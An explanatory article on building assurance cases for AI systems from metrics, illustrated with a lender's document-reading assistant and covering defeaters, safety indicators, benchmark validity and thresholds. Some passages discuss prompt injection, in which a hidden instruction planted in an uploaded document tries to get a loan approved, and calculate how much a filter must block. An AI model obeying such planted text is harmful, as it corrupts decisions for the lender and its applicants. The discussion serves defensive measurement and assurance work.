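# Assuring AI systems with metrics: how to build and judge a case from measured evidence

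## What an assurance case is and where numbers enter it

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. Operators of British nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have used safety cases for decades, and since about 2024 AI developers and government institutes have been adapting the method to AI. A case usually informs a decision, such as whether to build, buy, license or release a system. The developer writes it, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it for faults, and then it goes to the people making the decision.

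*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a safety case from a collection of relevant information and from a checklist of good practice. In a safety case, a developer who reports that the design follows a standard, or that testers used the best techniques available, must also explain why those facts make the system safe enough. The reader assumes that the system is unsafe until the explanation convinces them.

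### Where the practice came from

The method grew out of accidents. A fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957 led to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, revised in 1965, which introduced licences and the duty to produce a safety case, according to *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), a review of six British industries. In July 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea led to 167 deaths. The first of the public inquiry's 106 recommendations, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation. The offshore regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, according to the HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Railways followed in 1994, after a fire at King's Cross station, an accident at Clapham and a privatisation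 that split the network among many firms.

Before these changes, regulators mostly prescribed how to build things, and a firm claimed safety by meeting the rules. Under the newer approach, the regulator sets a goal and the firm must show that it has reached that goal. This leaves room for new technology but makes the reviewer's job harder, since every firm may argue differently.

It is unclear whether safety cases make anything safer. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation with safety cases works better than regulation without them. Industries adopted them because writing the reasoning down seemed plainly better than leaving it unstated. Air traffic services write safety cases, but aircraft certification does not require them, and aircraft still have an extremely low accident rate. A poor safety case can also turn safety work into box-ticking. An official review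 of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft criticised how its safety case was written and assessed.

In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies for managing severe risks. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace this history in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* and object that AI safety cases leave out part of the original practice. In the older industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is scrapped. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made over years of development, and testing it by firing birds into it is only one step. AI developers, they argue, tend to test a finished model, find no problem and conclude that they can release it.

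Practice has since moved some way towards addressing that criticism. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It describes full safety cases as a "north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

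### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is material that a reviewer can inspect, such as test results, design documents and logs. The argument explains why the evidence bears on the claim. The ICO's *Argument-based assurance cases* gives an example in which the claim is that a system is sufficiently robust. The ICO is the UK's data protection regulator, and this guidance is now under review. In the example, the argument is that developers trained the system on inputs deliberately distorted to imitate harsh conditions, and the evidence is the documentation of that training. The documentation may prove that the training took place without showing that the system became robust.

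Two notations are common. In Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), the author draws the three parts as linked boxes. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that Assurance 2.0, a recent version of the method, treats arguments as "bridging rules" from what people know or assume to the claim, and adds side claims that justify a bridge. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has a published standard in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), calls a claim a goal, an argument step a strategy, and a reference to evidence a solution. GSN also has separate boxes for context, justification and assumption. *Model Elements in GSN*, from the software maker Astah, defines an assumption as a statement that the author intentionally leaves unsupported. Marking a statement as an assumption shows the reviewer where the support stops.

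### A lender's assistant

A hypothetical lender handles 100,000 loan applications a year. Applicants upload documents such as payslips and bank statements. An AI assistant reads them, extracts figures such as income and existing debt, and recommends approving the loan, declining it or referring it to a loan officer. The lender's rules also require controls on each application: an identity check, a saved record of what the assistant read and recommended, and a loan officer's review of any recommendation to decline.

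The lender has plenty to assure, even though its system poses little risk of physical accidents such as explosions and crashes. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written largely by US Defense Department staff, starts every case with the broad claim that, within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. The lender places four narrower claims under a claim of this kind.

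1. The assistant makes serious reading errors in fewer than 1 in 1,000 applications.
2. Text that someone has planted in an uploaded document, such as a hidden instruction to approve the loan, does not change decisions.
3. The lender treats creditworthy applicants of different groups alike.
4. The required controls operate on every application.

The lender's case for the first claim, in the terms of GSN, might look like this.

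| Element | What the lender writes |
| --- | --- |
| Goal (claim) | The assistant makes a serious reading error in fewer than 1 in 1,000 applications. |
| Context | Personal loans, documents in English, the current version of the assistant. An error is serious if it changes the recommendation. |
| Strategy (argument) | Estimate the error rate in use from the error rate on past applications for which the lender knows the correct readings. |
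| Justification | If the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, a run of 4,000 applications without a serious error would be very unlikely. |
| Assumption | Next year's documents will resemble those in the archive. |
| Solution (evidence) | A test report: the assistant read 4,000 past applications, drawn at random, and made no serious error. |

The test result is one row of six. A reader with only that row would know that the assistant made no serious error in 4,000 attempts, but not what counted as serious, which loans the test covered, or why 4,000 attempts were enough.

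An assurance case can also have numbers in its claims and scope. The lender's claim sets a limit of 1 in 1,000. In the case that Buhl and colleagues sketch for a general-purpose model, the objective is to keep the yearly probability that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below 1 in 10 million. The sketch also uses a number to limit its scope, since the developer must write a new case once further training uses more than about a tenth of the original training's computing power.

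### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument might be wrong. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in current wind conditions. The claim holds unless there is unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up, and that exception is the defeater.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters into three kinds by what they attack, and the lender's small case is open to all three. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. For example, loan officers might find three applications with the wrong income during a trial week. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. The staff who prepared the correct readings may have already seen the assistant's output and copied some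 of its mistakes. An undercutting defeater attacks the step from the evidence to the claim, even if the evidence is sound and the claim is true. If the archive holds only clean scans and a fifth of new applicants send photographs from their phones, a perfect score on the archive is weak evidence that the assistant reads photographs correctly.

The lender then has to settle each defeater. Under *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the team either refutes the defeater with evidence or sustains it and must change the argument or the system. The lender could test the assistant on photographs, or stop accepting them. A case remains incomplete until its authors have dismissed every defeater or openly accepted it as a remaining doubt. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) asks them to search for defeaters systematically and to record the answered ones in the case, so that a later reviewer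 can check the answers.

Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and found that teams document defeaters inconsistently, often without noting who raised them or why someone dismissed them. The people who write a case are poorly placed to attack it. To address this, OpenAI's guidelines for training runs bring in someone from another team, according to 卜's news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. That person looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond.

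### Metrics, indicators, KPIs and SPIs

A metric is a measured quantity, and it becomes an indicator when someone uses it as evidence for or against a claim. A key performance indicator (KPI) shows how well a system or an organisation meets its goals, whether or not those goals concern safety. The lender's average time to a decision is a KPI.

The term "safety performance indicator" (SPI) appears in ANSI/UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, which defines it loosely enough to fit almost any metric related to safety. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) narrows the term to a metric paired with a threshold, used to test a particular claim in the safety case. The metric's value must come from measurement rather than theory. A value that meets the threshold supports the claim, while one that misses it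 shows that the claim is false and someone must repair the case. A metric that lacks a threshold or a claim is not an SPI, even if it seems to concern safety.

Their example is how smoothly a self-driving car takes corners. Smoothness makes a good KPI because passengers care about it, but it may have little or nothing to do with how often the car crashes. Until someone shows a link, the developer has no grounds for using smoothness to support a safety claim. The converse mistake is to assume that a number is an SPI because it sounds dangerous. Suppose one camera misses 1% of the objects it should detect. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the car's other sensors detect, and the 1% figure alone has no threshold that takes them into account.

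A threshold can also apply to a whole fleet rather than to one vehicle. If the case allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres, a single incident may be within the allowed rate. Only the record of the entire fleet can show whether incidents are too frequent.

Koopman and Kane see SPIs mainly as protection against what the people who wrote a case missed. A defeater is a doubt that somebody has thought of, but an SPI can reveal one that nobody did, because a measurement can cross its threshold whether or not anyone foresaw the cause. Developers therefore keep measuring after release. The lender's case is broader than a safety case, but each of its indicators must also be tied to a threshold and a claim.

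Indicators also differ in timing. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions, or loans that the lender granted on a misread income. Leading indicators measure conditions that come before harm, such as pedestrians that a single sensor failed to detect, or the share of uploaded pages too blurred to read reliably. Lagging indicators measure what people care about, but they arrive late, and where accidents are rare they may stay at zero for years even at a badly run site. Sujan and colleagues report that the petrochemical industry has been looking for indicators that would identify vulnerable sites earlier. Using a leading indicator adds a step to the argument. The lender would have to show that blurred pages do lead to serious errors, and a reviewer could challenge that step like any other.

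### Why a dashboard is not a case

Many organisations already have dashboards of measurements. The Health Foundation's *A proactive approach to safety management* (2013) contrasts dashboards, which summarise data, with safety cases, which use risk assessments, incident reports and operating experience to examine how a service stays safe. A summary of outcomes can't show whether good outcomes came from design or luck.

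Suppose the lender's dashboard shows four figures, all green. The assistant reads 99.2% of fields correctly, attacks using planted text succeed in 0.5% of trials, the approval rates of two groups differ by one percentage point, and every application has a complete record. The dashboard doesn't show which claim each figure supports, in what context, or what value would refute that claim.

With 40 fields to an application, the assistant reads 4 million fields a year and gets 32,000 wrong. The lender's first claim allows fewer than 100 applications a year with a serious error, meaning one that changes a recommendation. If one in 300 of the errors is serious, and no two serious errors fall in the same application, about 107 applications are affected and the claim is false. If only one in 3,000 is serious, about 11 are affected and the claim is true, but the dashboard shows 99.2% in both cases.

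The other figures are no easier to use. Without a threshold, nobody can tell whether a 0.5% attack success rate supports or refutes the second claim. The approval rates cover all applicants, but the third claim concerns creditworthy ones. A complete record may show only that the software saved an entry, but the fourth claim also requires that a loan officer reviewed the declines.

Teams that test and report separately can also miss the same weakness. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot that passes two reviews. Security testers look for familiar software flaws but do not try altered inputs, while a safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable. Neither group discovers that a misleading pattern in front of the robot's camera could make it move dangerously. If both sets of results were presented as support for an overall claim that the robot moves safely, a reviewer examining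 that claim could ask who had tested for such patterns.

A CAE diagram can leave out the reasoning that connects evidence to claims. Feakins and colleagues point to a published CAE framework for AI in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. A reader of that diagram can see the results meant to support the claim, but has to guess why they would rule out an attack nobody has seen before.

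## Turning a broad claim into things that can be measured

Each of the lender's four claims contains a word that nobody can measure directly: "serious", "change", "alike" and "operate". Before the lender can test a claim, it has to replace that word with a countable event.

### Describing the system and its setting

A tester first needs to know which system a claim covers, who uses the system and under what conditions. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) work through an air traffic control example in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*. Their system is a digital twin, a simulation of British airspace built on real flight data. Developers use it to train and test AI controllers. The top claim is that the twin has sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses.

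Nobody could test that sentence as it stands, so Keane and colleagues attach six definitions to it. One limits the airspace to the region handled by the London Area Control Centre, between 19,500 and 66,000 feet, which lets them ignore most drones and helicopters. They define accuracy as how closely the twin matches recorded data, on a chosen metric with a threshold. Fidelity covers whether the twin includes every relevant component, in enough detail, without breaking physical laws. Accuracy and fidelity need separate tests because a simulated aircraft could finish close to where the real one did and still make a turn that no aircraft can make. Their case sets out the evidence they would have to produce, and they do not yet claim to have assured the twin.

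The lender has limited its claim to personal loans, documents in English and the current version of the assistant. It should also write down how people use the assistant's output. A loan officer reviews every recommendation to decline, but no rule requires anyone to check a recommendation to approve. A misreading that leads to a wrong approval is therefore more likely to reach a customer than one that leads to a wrong decline.

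### Listing harms before choosing metrics

If the assistant reads an income as higher than it is, the lender may grant a loan that the borrower can't repay. If it reads the income as lower, the lender may refuse a creditworthy person. A count of correctly read fields gives the two errors equal weight. *Statement 12* of the Australian Government's AI standard requires agencies to work out the possible harms of wrong outputs, such as false positives and false negatives. It also tells them to choose several complementary metrics, because a single one can create false confidence.

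The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, follows a similar order. *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists its four functions as Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Map, an organisation describes the system's purpose, users and setting, and estimates how likely and how large each impact is. It can base these estimates on past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and comments from outsiders. Under Measure, it then assesses the risks it identified under Map.

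Under Measure 1, the organisation chooses metrics, starting with the most significant risks, and records any risks that it will not or cannot measure. It regularly reviews whether the metrics are still appropriate, with help from people who were not front-line developers of the system. Measure 2 lists what to evaluate, including safety, security, privacy and fairness. The organisation should measure performance in conditions similar to deployment and document how far the results generalise. Measure 2.13 covers evaluating the metrics and test processes themselves, and Measure 3 covers tracking risks over time.

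NIST leaves the choice of formulas and limits to each organisation. Two lenders could therefore both follow Measure 2.11, on fairness, even if the same decisions would be fair by one lender's metric and unfair by the other's. In an assurance case, each lender would also have to explain why its metric fits its claim.

Version 1.0, from 2023, is the last finished edition of the framework. According to a notice on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment on 9 December, called the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence". Its emblem still shows the same four functions.

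### Splitting the claim

A split is sound if the parent claim must be true whenever all its sub-claims are true. Suppose the lender splits its first claim by cause of error: the assistant recognises characters correctly, picks the right figure from the page and adds up several payslips correctly. All three could be true of an assistant that sometimes skips a page. The lender could add a sub-claim about skipped pages, but there might be other causes that nobody has thought of. A split by type of document (digital file, scan, photograph, anything else) has no such gap, because every upload fits one of the types. Knowing the causes of errors helps the lender repair the assistant, but to test the claim it should count serious errors whatever their cause.

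Splitting by type can also uncover a problem that an average hides. Suppose 80,000 applications a year arrive as clean files, with a serious error in 2 of every 10,000, and 20,000 arrive as photographs, with a serious error in 40 of every 10,000. The total is 96 serious errors in 100,000 applications, so the first claim is true. But 80 of the 96 affect people who sent photographs, and their error rate is 20 times everyone else's. The lender may decide it needs a separate claim for photographs.

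Each claim then gets an indicator, a source of data and an observation that would refute it.

| Claim | Indicator | Data source | Observation that would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious reading errors affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 applications | Share of checked applications in which a misread document changes the recommendation | A random sample of applications, whose documents people read again | More serious errors than a rate below 1 in 1,000 could plausibly produce |
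| Planted text does not change decisions | Share of test attacks that change a decision | Trial applications in which testers plant instructions | A planted instruction that changes a decision |
| Creditworthy applicants of different groups receive like treatment | Difference in approval rates among creditworthy applicants | Decisions, group membership and a record of who was creditworthy | A difference above the lender's limit |
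| The required controls operate on every application | Share of applications with proof that each control took place | Records of identity checks, saved outputs and officers' reviews | A declined application that no officer reviewed |

Filling in the last column shows where the claims are badly worded. The second and fourth claims allow no exceptions, so a single counterexample refutes either one. If the lender would accept a few failures, it should put a rate in the claim. The third row needs data that the lender doesn't have, because it never finds out whether the people it declined would have repaid. Unless it can find a reasonable substitute for this data, it should list that part of the claim as something it cannot measure.

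### Whether the indicator measures the right thing

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) breaks it into questions that the lender could ask about its archive of 4,000 past applications.

1. Does the test cover the whole property, or only the part that is easy to measure? An archive without photographs fails here.
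2. Does the score track measures of related things, and not measures of unrelated ones? A version of the assistant that makes more serious errors in the test should also need more corrections from loan officers.
3. Does the score predict results in use? A later section deals with the reasons why it may not.

Getting the same score every time doesn't answer any of these questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls reliability necessary but insufficient, since a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) can reproduce its score while consistently leaving out part of what it should measure. Developers use benchmarks to compare models, and a lender choosing a model for its assistant will see many benchmark scores.

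Many of those scores have little evidence behind them. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and had 29 experts review the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. About 78% of the papers defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid. The percentages are approximate because two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately. The review ends in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

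Bean and colleagues illustrate the sampling problem with a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator, so the examiners pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses the questions also tests models on these easy numbers, and a good score on it doesn't predict how a model handles larger ones. The lender could make a similar mistake by testing only on applications that its staff found easy to process.

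Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks with the same label measure the same property. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight benchmarks with technical problems, and compared how the rest ranked the models. If two benchmarks measure the same property, a model that ranks high on one should rank high on the other. But correlations between safety benchmarks with the same label were frequently close to zero or negative for refusal of harmful requests, detection of unsafe content, and bias. Ability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Those for reasoning and those for knowledge ranked models so similarly that they may not measure different things.

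Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format (such as multiple choice, or free answers graded by another model) predicted similar rankings of models about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

BBQ-accuracy, a widely used score that is supposed to measure bias, correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A typical question describes a man and a woman who go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model that picks the man may be prejudiced or may reason badly. According to Desai and colleagues, this is often the only bias score companies report when they release a model. If a lender cited it to support its third claim, the evidence might reflect the model's reasoning ability rather than its bias.

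As Desai and colleagues point out, "bias" may cover several properties that vary independently, so weak correlations do not prove that the safety benchmarks are badly made. Either way, a reviewer of an assurance case can't accept "low bias" as evidence without knowing which kind of bias the test measured.

### From legal duties to indicators

Laws are another source of broad claims. *Towards Trustworthy AI in Critical Systems* (De Santis and Esposito, 2025) starts from the EU's AI Act, which requires an assessment of how certain high-risk systems affect fundamental rights. It combines the Act with ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard for assessing the impact of AI systems, and pairs each duty with an indicator and a data source. The Act gives no numerical thresholds for qualities such as accuracy.

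The indicator for human oversight is the median time between a recommendation appearing on a clinician's screen and the clinician accepting, overriding or acknowledging it. The indicator for transparency is the share of recommendations that come with a faithful and sufficiently complete explanation. For the duty to monitor a system, the indicator is the time between detecting a change in its data or performance and taking the first corrective step. In a pilot on a clinical system for diabetes risk, the oversight time exceeded acceptable limits under simulated heavy workloads, and unusual recommendations often lacked a full explanation. Accuracy tests alone would have missed both problems.

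De Santis and Esposito acknowledge that the mapping depends on expert interpretation, and the oversight indicator shows how much of a requirement a measure can miss. By their summary, the Act requires human intervention to be possible and meaningful. A clinician who clicks "accept" after one second without reading would have an excellent response time without providing any oversight. A fast response is therefore weak evidence of oversight, although a slow one is evidence of a problem. The lender would face the same difficulty if it timed its loan officers' reviews of declined applications.

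### Types of claim, argument and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers templates for building such cases. The work, mainly from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, draws on a review of 112 studies. The templates sort claims into three types.

- Assertion-based claims say that a system is safe, either outright or in comparison with something else. The comparative kind is called a marginal claim: the assistant makes no more serious errors than the staff who used to read the documents.
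- Constrained claims hold only within limits, such as documents in English.
- Capability-limited claims rest on what the system cannot do. The lender might claim that its assistant has no means of paying out money.

The choice of claim affects which arguments are available. Lee and colleagues describe six types, which overlap by design. The right-hand column applies them to the lender.

| Type of argument | How it works | The lender's version |
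| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrative | Layers of controls together meet the safety criteria | If the assistant misreads a document and recommends declining, an officer's review can catch the mistake |
| Comparative | The system does no worse than an accepted alternative | The assistant makes no more serious errors than staff did |
| Risk-based | Estimated risk is within a limit, or the system follows a risk framework | The rate of serious errors is below 1 in 1,000 |
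| Causal | The team found the cause of a failure and removed it | The assistant skipped the backs of two-sided scans, and a software change fixed this |
| Capability-oriented | The system cannot do the harmful thing | The assistant has no access to the payment system |
| Normative | The system meets a recognised standard | The lender follows a published standard for managing AI |

Evidence comes in seven kinds: tests and user studies, comparisons with people or other systems, models of risk, expert judgement, formal proofs, records from operation, and studies of a model's internal workings. Different claims need different kinds. A formal proof could support the claim about payments, because that claim concerns a fixed rule about access, but the lender has to test the assistant to find out whether it reads blurred payslips correctly.

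Some of the sample arguments need more support than their wording suggests. One is that a new language model is safe because it does at least as well as ChatGPT and Gemini on safety benchmarks. Given the findings of Desai and colleagues, a reviewer should ask which benchmarks the developer chose, since others with the same label might rank the models differently. Another is that a system follows the company's safety framework, and no system that follows the framework poses unacceptable risks. The second premise is a very broad claim and needs its own evidence.

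Lee and colleagues found similar gaps in the studies they reviewed. Researchers who claimed that a system was "no worse" than another often gave no numerical limit or didn't say whether anyone had ever assured the older system. No more than a tenth of the studies linked their claims to monitoring after release.

### When there is no correct answer

CSIRO's worked example is a government system for evaluating tenders, the bids that suppliers submit for public contracts. Two people normally score each bid independently and settle their differences through discussion or a third person. In the pilot, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, replaced one of the two. Its instructions included the bid and the scoring criteria. The team did not train it on past decisions, because a model trained on them would agree with human reviewers partly by imitation.

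Tenders have no answer key, only the judgements of earlier reviewers, who also disagreed with each other. The team therefore made a marginal claim, that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one, and measured agreement as a substitute for accuracy. On 200 synthetic tenders, pairs of human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and human-AI pairs 2.8%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new process can be safely adopted.

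The result helps rule out gross failure, because a model that misunderstood the criteria or scored at random would have disagreed with its human partner far more often. But it is poor evidence that the AI is better. If the percentages are shares of the 200 tenders, each kind of pair disagreed on about six, and the difference between them is less than half a tender.

The acceptance limit of 5% is also hard to interpret. The study defines it as a limit on the difference between the two processes, but then compares it with the 2.8% inconsistency rate. If the limit applies to the rate, a human-AI pair could be inconsistent 4.9% of the time and pass. If it applies to the difference, the pair could be inconsistent up to 8% of the time and pass. Either way, a process clearly less consistent than the old one could qualify as "no worse".

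Even perfect agreement wouldn't establish the larger claim, because two reviewers can make the same mistake. Suppose 20 of the 200 bids lack a required insurance certificate and both reviewers miss this every time. They agree on all 20, so errors in a tenth of the bids don't raise the inconsistency rate. A second reviewer is valuable partly because they notice different things. An AI that exactly reproduced its partner's judgement would get the best agreement score but catch nothing its partner missed. Agreement also doesn't measure fairness. The team assessed fairness separately, but its argument quotes results only for consistency.

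Conditions in use also differ from those in the trial, where the human and the AI assessed the bids independently. The system is meant to give the remaining reviewer structured assessments and justifications, and reading them may incline the reviewer to agree. Agreement could then rise without any improvement in the decisions.

Synthetic bids can partly solve this problem. Whoever writes them can leave out a certificate or insert a false total, so at least one question about each bid has a known answer. The team could then count how often each pair catches the fault.

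### Who decides that a document was misread

The lender is in a better position, because a careful reader can usually find the income on a payslip. The lender's first claim is about misread documents that change the recommendation, not about accuracy in general. To find them, a checker reads the original documents and writes down the correct figures. The lender then works out what the recommendation would have been with those figures. For example, the assistant might read £2,400 a month on a payslip as £4,200 and recommend approval. If the correct figure leads to a referral, the application counts as a serious error.

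The checker should correct all the figures in an application at once, because two mistakes can cancel out. If an income and a debt are each £300 too high, correcting both may leave the recommendation unchanged. If the lender reruns the assistant on the corrected figures, the recommendation could also change by chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. The lender can avoid this problem by applying its written lending rules to the original and corrected figures, or by running the assistant several times on each set.

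Some photographs are too blurred for anyone to read. *Statement 12* tells agencies to check that their metrics work properly when a system has too little information. The lender could require a referral when a document is unreadable, and count any recommendation to approve or decline based on a guess as a serious error.

The people who built the assistant should not make these rulings, because every serious error counts against their work. Two trained checkers could read each application without seeing the assistant's output. If any of the three readings, including the assistant's, differ in a way that affects the recommendation, a senior loan officer from outside the development team would decide without knowing which reading came from the assistant. The officer should also examine some applications on which all three readings agree, in case all three are wrong.

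Checkers also make errors, and these matter when the error rate being measured is so low. In a sample of 4,000 applications, an assistant exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000 would make about four serious errors, while a single checker who makes a mistake on one application in 200 would make about 20. The lender can measure how often its checkers make mistakes by mixing in documents whose figures it already knows.

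The sample also has to include approvals. Loan officers look at every recommendation to decline, so they will see many of the incomes that the assistant misread as lower than they were. A borrower whose income it misread as higher has received the loan and has little reason to complain, so the lender may not learn of the mistake until the repayments stop.

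## Setting thresholds

The lender's first claim allows serious reading errors in fewer than 1 in 1,000 applications. The lender could have set that limit by working back from the harm it will tolerate, comparing the assistant with the staff who used to read the documents, asking how far it can reasonably reduce errors, or following a legal rule. These methods can produce very different limits for the same system.

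### Working back from tolerated harm

A risk tolerance is the level of harm an organisation, or society, is willing to accept. Suppose the lender's board decides that misread documents must put fewer than 20 borrowers a year into loans they can't repay. Staff estimate that 40% of serious errors lead to a wrong approval, and that half of those borrowers can't repay. At those rates, 100 serious errors would produce 40 wrong approvals and 20 unaffordable loans. The assistant must therefore make fewer than 100 serious errors in 100,000 applications, a rate below 1 in 1,000.

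A reviewer can challenge each step of this calculation. For example, if 60% of serious errors lead to a wrong approval, 100 errors produce 30 unaffordable loans, and the limit should be about 67 errors a year. The board has said nothing about people who are wrongly refused a loan, so that harm needs its own tolerance.

In aviation, the regulator sets the tolerance. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's limit on failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely. The limit is less than one per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

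Developers of the most capable AI models have no comparable accident record for estimating probabilities. Campos and colleagues want these developers eventually to express risk tolerance as probability times severity. For now, they would accept a probability attached to a described scenario, such as a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They argue that regulators should set the acceptable probability through a democratic process. Without such a threshold, a developer sets its tolerance implicitly when it decides which safeguards are enough, and outsiders can't tell what level it chose.

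### Comparison, reasonable effort and law

An organisation that lacks a trustworthy risk model may still know how well its old process worked. If staff made serious reading errors in 3 of every 1,000 applications, the lender could require the assistant to do no worse, which would allow 300 errors a year. This method doesn't require an estimate of how errors turn into harm. But perhaps nobody ever decided that 300 errors were acceptable. The assistant's errors may also be more concentrated than staff mistakes, which are scattered across applicants. If the assistant misreads one of an employer's payslips, it may misread all of that employer's payslips.

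Some AI developers compare their risk with that of competitors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) warns that this could weaken standards across the industry. Five firms could each show that their model adds little to the risk from the other four, while the total keeps growing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) permits such arguments, but if one plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve the risk report.

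British health and safety law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". This means an employer must keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. This test can require more than a fixed limit does, as the lender's photographed applications show. In the earlier example, the assistant met the 1 in 1,000 limit with 96 serious errors a year, 80 of them on photographs. Suppose a person could check all 20,000 photographed applications for £150,000 a year and prevent 60 of those errors. Preventing each error would cost £2,500. If a serious error does £4,000 of harm on average, the lender should pay for the checks even though it already meets the limit.

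The drawback is that a reviewer needs both the error rate and an estimate of what the rejected precautions would have cost, and that estimate usually comes from the firm that would have paid for them. A very dangerous system could also pass if nobody can make it safer at a reasonable price, so regulators often combine this test with an upper limit on risk.

A legal limit applies to every firm and takes the choice away from the people who would profit from a lax one. American employment regulators have a similar numerical guide, the four-fifths rule, for comparing the rates at which employers select different groups. For AI, lawmakers have mostly left the numbers to developers. Developers whose models pose systemic (very large-scale) risks can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as a way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Those that sign must give the EU's AI Office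 a framework for managing those risks. Signatories also commit to defining measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached, and to leaving a safety margin, but the code does not specify where the tiers should lie.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of a fine may discourage developers from making precise commitments, because a regulator could more easily prove that a developer broke a numerical limit than a promise to act "as appropriate".

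### Pairing a risk with a safeguard

A threshold is of little use unless someone has decided what happens when a measurement crosses it. Campos and colleagues propose setting thresholds in pairs. A key risk indicator (KRI) measures the size of a source of risk, such as a model's success at a dangerous task. A key control indicator (KCI) measures how well a safeguard works. If the KRI reaches its threshold, the KCI must reach a matching one, so that the remaining risk stays within the developer's risk tolerance. Once the developer has fixed the tolerance and the KRI threshold, it can use the risk model to work out the weakest acceptable safeguard.

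The lender's second claim, that planted text does not change decisions, allows no exceptions. Suppose the lender rewrites it to tolerate at most five changed decisions a year, and expects 1,000 applications a year to contain planted instructions. A filter removes some of these instructions before the assistant reads the documents. The KRI is the share of planted instructions that the assistant obeys when no filter is in place, and the KCI is the share that the filter removes. The lender then needs:

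1,000 × (share that the filter misses) × (share that the assistant obeys) ≤ 5

| Assistant obeys (KRI) | Changed decisions a year without a filter | Filter must remove at least (KCI) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 5 | Nothing |
| 2% | 20 | 75% |
| 10% | 100 | 95% |
| 40% | 400 | 98.75% |

Suppose the assistant obeys 2% of planted instructions and the filter removes 80% of them. About four decisions a year change, which is within the tolerance. If the lender then switches to a new model that follows instructions more readily and obeys 10%, 20 decisions a year change with the same filter. The lender must either find a filter that removes 95% or go back to the old model.

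If the best available filter removes only 90%, the lender can't use any model that follows more than 5% of planted instructions. Campos and colleagues think frontier developers are often in this position. These developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks, so they would mainly have to limit what their models can do to stay within a tolerance.

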